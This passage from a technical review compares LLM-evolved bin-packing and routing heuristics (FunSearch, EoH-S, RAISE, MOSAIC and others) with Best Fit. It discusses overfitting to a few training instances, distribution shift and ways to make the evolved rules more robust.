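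Two thresholds also take far fewer bits to describe than a 25-line program. With a capacity of 150, there are 22,801 pairs of whole-number thresholds, and the union bound requires 2,745 instances instead of 139,000. This count assumes that the family of rules is fixed before the sample is drawn. Herrmann and Pallez found the family by studying programs that FunSearch had evolved, so the bound would apply to new instances but not to FunSearch's original 20.

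The family also did better than the classical and evolved rules on the other uniform and Weibull distributions tested. That comparison favours the family, because its thresholds were retuned for each distribution while the evolved programs kept their old constants. With fixed thresholds, the simple rule is just as specialised as the evolved programs. If every item is smaller than b, it can use up to C/(C − b) times as many bins as necessary, where C is the capacity, or 19% more for b = 24 and C = 150. The idea transfers to other distributions if the thresholds are retuned, which takes a few minutes on a laptop, but only when there are few small items and the sequence is long enough.

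### Sampling error or distribution shift

Testing a rule on new instances from its training distribution can separate sampling error from distribution shift, because only sampling error can make the rule do worse on them than it did in training. By this test, the main failures are due to shift. The Weibull rule had a loss of 0.69% on new instances from its training distribution and an average loss of 113% across the other datasets. The uniform rule's losses below 90 items are also due to shift, in this case a change in sequence length. Training on a million more instances of 120 items would still have favoured a rule that keeps bins open for later items. The clearest candidate for sampling error is the uniform rule retuned on five instances, which lost most of its advantage on new instances from the same distribution.

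The two causes are harder to separate if the firm will face many kinds of day. Each day might have its own distribution of parcel sizes, drawn from a wider distribution. Five sequences of 5,000 items with identical Weibull settings would then be a single draw from the wider distribution. Longer sequences measure that draw more precisely but give no information about other draws, much as repeated runs on one instance give no information about other instances. The firm would learn more from 25 days of 200 parcels than from one day of 5,000.

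### Sets of complementary heuristics

One response is to evolve a set of rules instead of a single rule. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolved sets of ten rules on 128 Weibull instances with 200 to 2,000 items and a capacity of 100. In every generation, the method builds the set greedily, as with the solver portfolios, counting only the loss of the best member on each instance. It also prompts the language model to write new rules based on the two whose results differ most.

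The test instances had larger capacities and up to 10,000 items, with five instances per combination. Liu and colleagues also reran FunSearch on the 128 instances.

| Capacity and items | Best Fit | FunSearch's published Weibull rule | FunSearch, rerun on 128 instances | Best of ten from EoH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 5,000 items | 1.61 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| 200, 10,000 items | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.14 |
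| 500, 1,000 items | 1.24 | 61.69 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 500, 10,000 items | 0.50 | 12.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The rerun avoided the severe failures but had almost no advantage over Best Fit. The more varied training instances may have led the search to a cautious rule. But the rerun also tried only 2,000 programs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instances.

The last column assumes that the packer knows which of the ten rules will do best. An online packer can't run all ten and keep the best solution, as a user can for many other problems, because it must load each parcel before the next arrives. It would need a selector, whose errors would raise the loss as they do in solver portfolios. The ten best rules from the FunSearch rerun had the same benefit of hindsight and still averaged 1.23% in the second row, so the differences between the rules matter.

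The gains on public benchmarks were mostly small. In the 2025 version of *EoH-S*, the set had a loss of 9.5% on one collection of ten hard instances, compared with 13.8% for the ten best rules from EoH. On four other collections, its loss was 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower than theirs.

### Training against harder instances

Another response is to let the training instances change during the search. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from five Weibull instances. Every five generations, a separate search looks within a set distance r of the original instances for an instance on which the current best rule does badly. The method adds this instance to the training set and rescores all the rules. The table gives average losses on five other size distributions, with 5,000 items and a capacity of 200. ReEvo is similar to EoH, but its language model also writes reflections on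 earlier results.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.95 |
| EoH | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 3.79 |
| top rule from an EoH-S set | 1.83 |
| RAISE, r = 0.001 | 2.86 |
| RAISE, r = 0.002 | 1.67 |
| RAISE, r = 0.005 | 2.02 |
| RAISE, r = 0.010 | 1.93 |

The result depends on r, and only r = 0.002 was clearly better than Best Fit. Choosing r from these results means selecting on test data, so 1.67 is probably a little too good. Across all 60 test datasets, *RAISE* reports an average loss of 1.95%, compared with about 2.10% for Best Fit. With only 1,000 items, Best Fit was still better at three of the four capacities. Without the search for hard instances, the loss rose to 3.60%, so that search accounts for most of the robustness.

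In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write both the packing rules and the instance generators. They treat rules and generators as opponents in a game and keep earlier versions of both, so a new rule can't succeed just by beating the latest generator. One generator produced sequences that looked easy at first but later left awkward gaps in the bins.

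The largest gain came on 28 hard instances with the items sorted from smallest to largest. Best Fit and EoH both had a loss of 40.0%, and the new method had a loss of 12.5%. With the same items in random order, the losses were 8.5% for Best Fit, 8.4% for EoH and 8.1% for the new method. EoH stayed close to Best Fit in these tests but did far worse in those of *RAISE*, so how badly a single evolved rule fails depends on the run and the test distribution.

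*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) combines both responses. It divides the possible instances into cells by measurable features and keeps a specialist rule for each occupied cell. To find new instances, it takes two rules and evolves instances on which one does much better than the other. Its tests cover the travelling salesman, knapsack and vehicle routing problems but not bin packing. After training on 50 cities, the best of five rules produced tours 10.96% longer than the optimum on new instances with 200 cities, compared with 14.05% for five rules from EoH-S. These problems aren't online, so a user can run all five rules and keep the best solution.

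The evolved instances explain only part of this success. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the training instances fixed, the average gap to the optimum rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. When they removed the cells and kept one general population of rules, it rose to 13.12%.

### Evolution across several problems

A firm may also face a new combination of constraints for which it has no instances. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, trained on four vehicle routing problems with one extra constraint each, such as delivery time windows or a maximum route length. Each problem had only ten training instances, with 50 customers. The method merges populations of rules from different problems, starting with those whose rules work fairly well on each other's instances, and then keeps four rules that complement one another.

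The test covered the basic problem and the 11 combinations of two or more constraints, with 1,000 instances of 100 customers for each. The average route length was 22.11, against 22.55 for the strongest competing method and 23.69 for a simple rule that always drives to the nearest feasible customer. The gain over the simple rule is substantial, but the gain over the competing method is about as large as the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.57). These scores use whichever of the four rules did best on each problem's test instances. Choosing among four rules on 1,000 instances adds little bias, but a firm would have to run all four to get the same benefit.

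### Rules from newer models

Sim and colleagues, and Herrmann and Pallez, examined rules from systems published in 2023 and 2024. Newer models might write better rules, and *RAISE* offers some evidence on this. Its versions of EoH and ReEvo used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, and their rules still had about twice the loss of Best Fit on new size distributions. A stronger model doesn't remove the problem if the search still selects rules by their performance on five similar instances.

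Recent searches still tune heuristics on a few instances. *POETS* (2026) describes a search that evolves rules on Weibull sequences of 5,000 items, tests them on sequences of 10,000, and averages over five simulated packings. The bin-packing training set in *EPOCH* (2026) also has only a few instances.

The search systems have changed more. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents write, run and debug each candidate before submitting it. The system found algorithms for wireless receivers that match or surpass the best known ones. Simulations score the candidates, and the usual trade-off between precision and search applies because more accurate simulations leave time for fewer generations.

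No published test seems to cover bin-packing rules written by the strongest models of late 2026. Such a test would take little work because Sim and colleagues have released their shuffled instances. Researchers could give a current system the original 20 uniform instances, then run the resulting rule unchanged on the 12 datasets alongside Best Fit. A second search using 20 instances from 20 different size distributions would show how much of any remaining failure comes from the choice of training instances.
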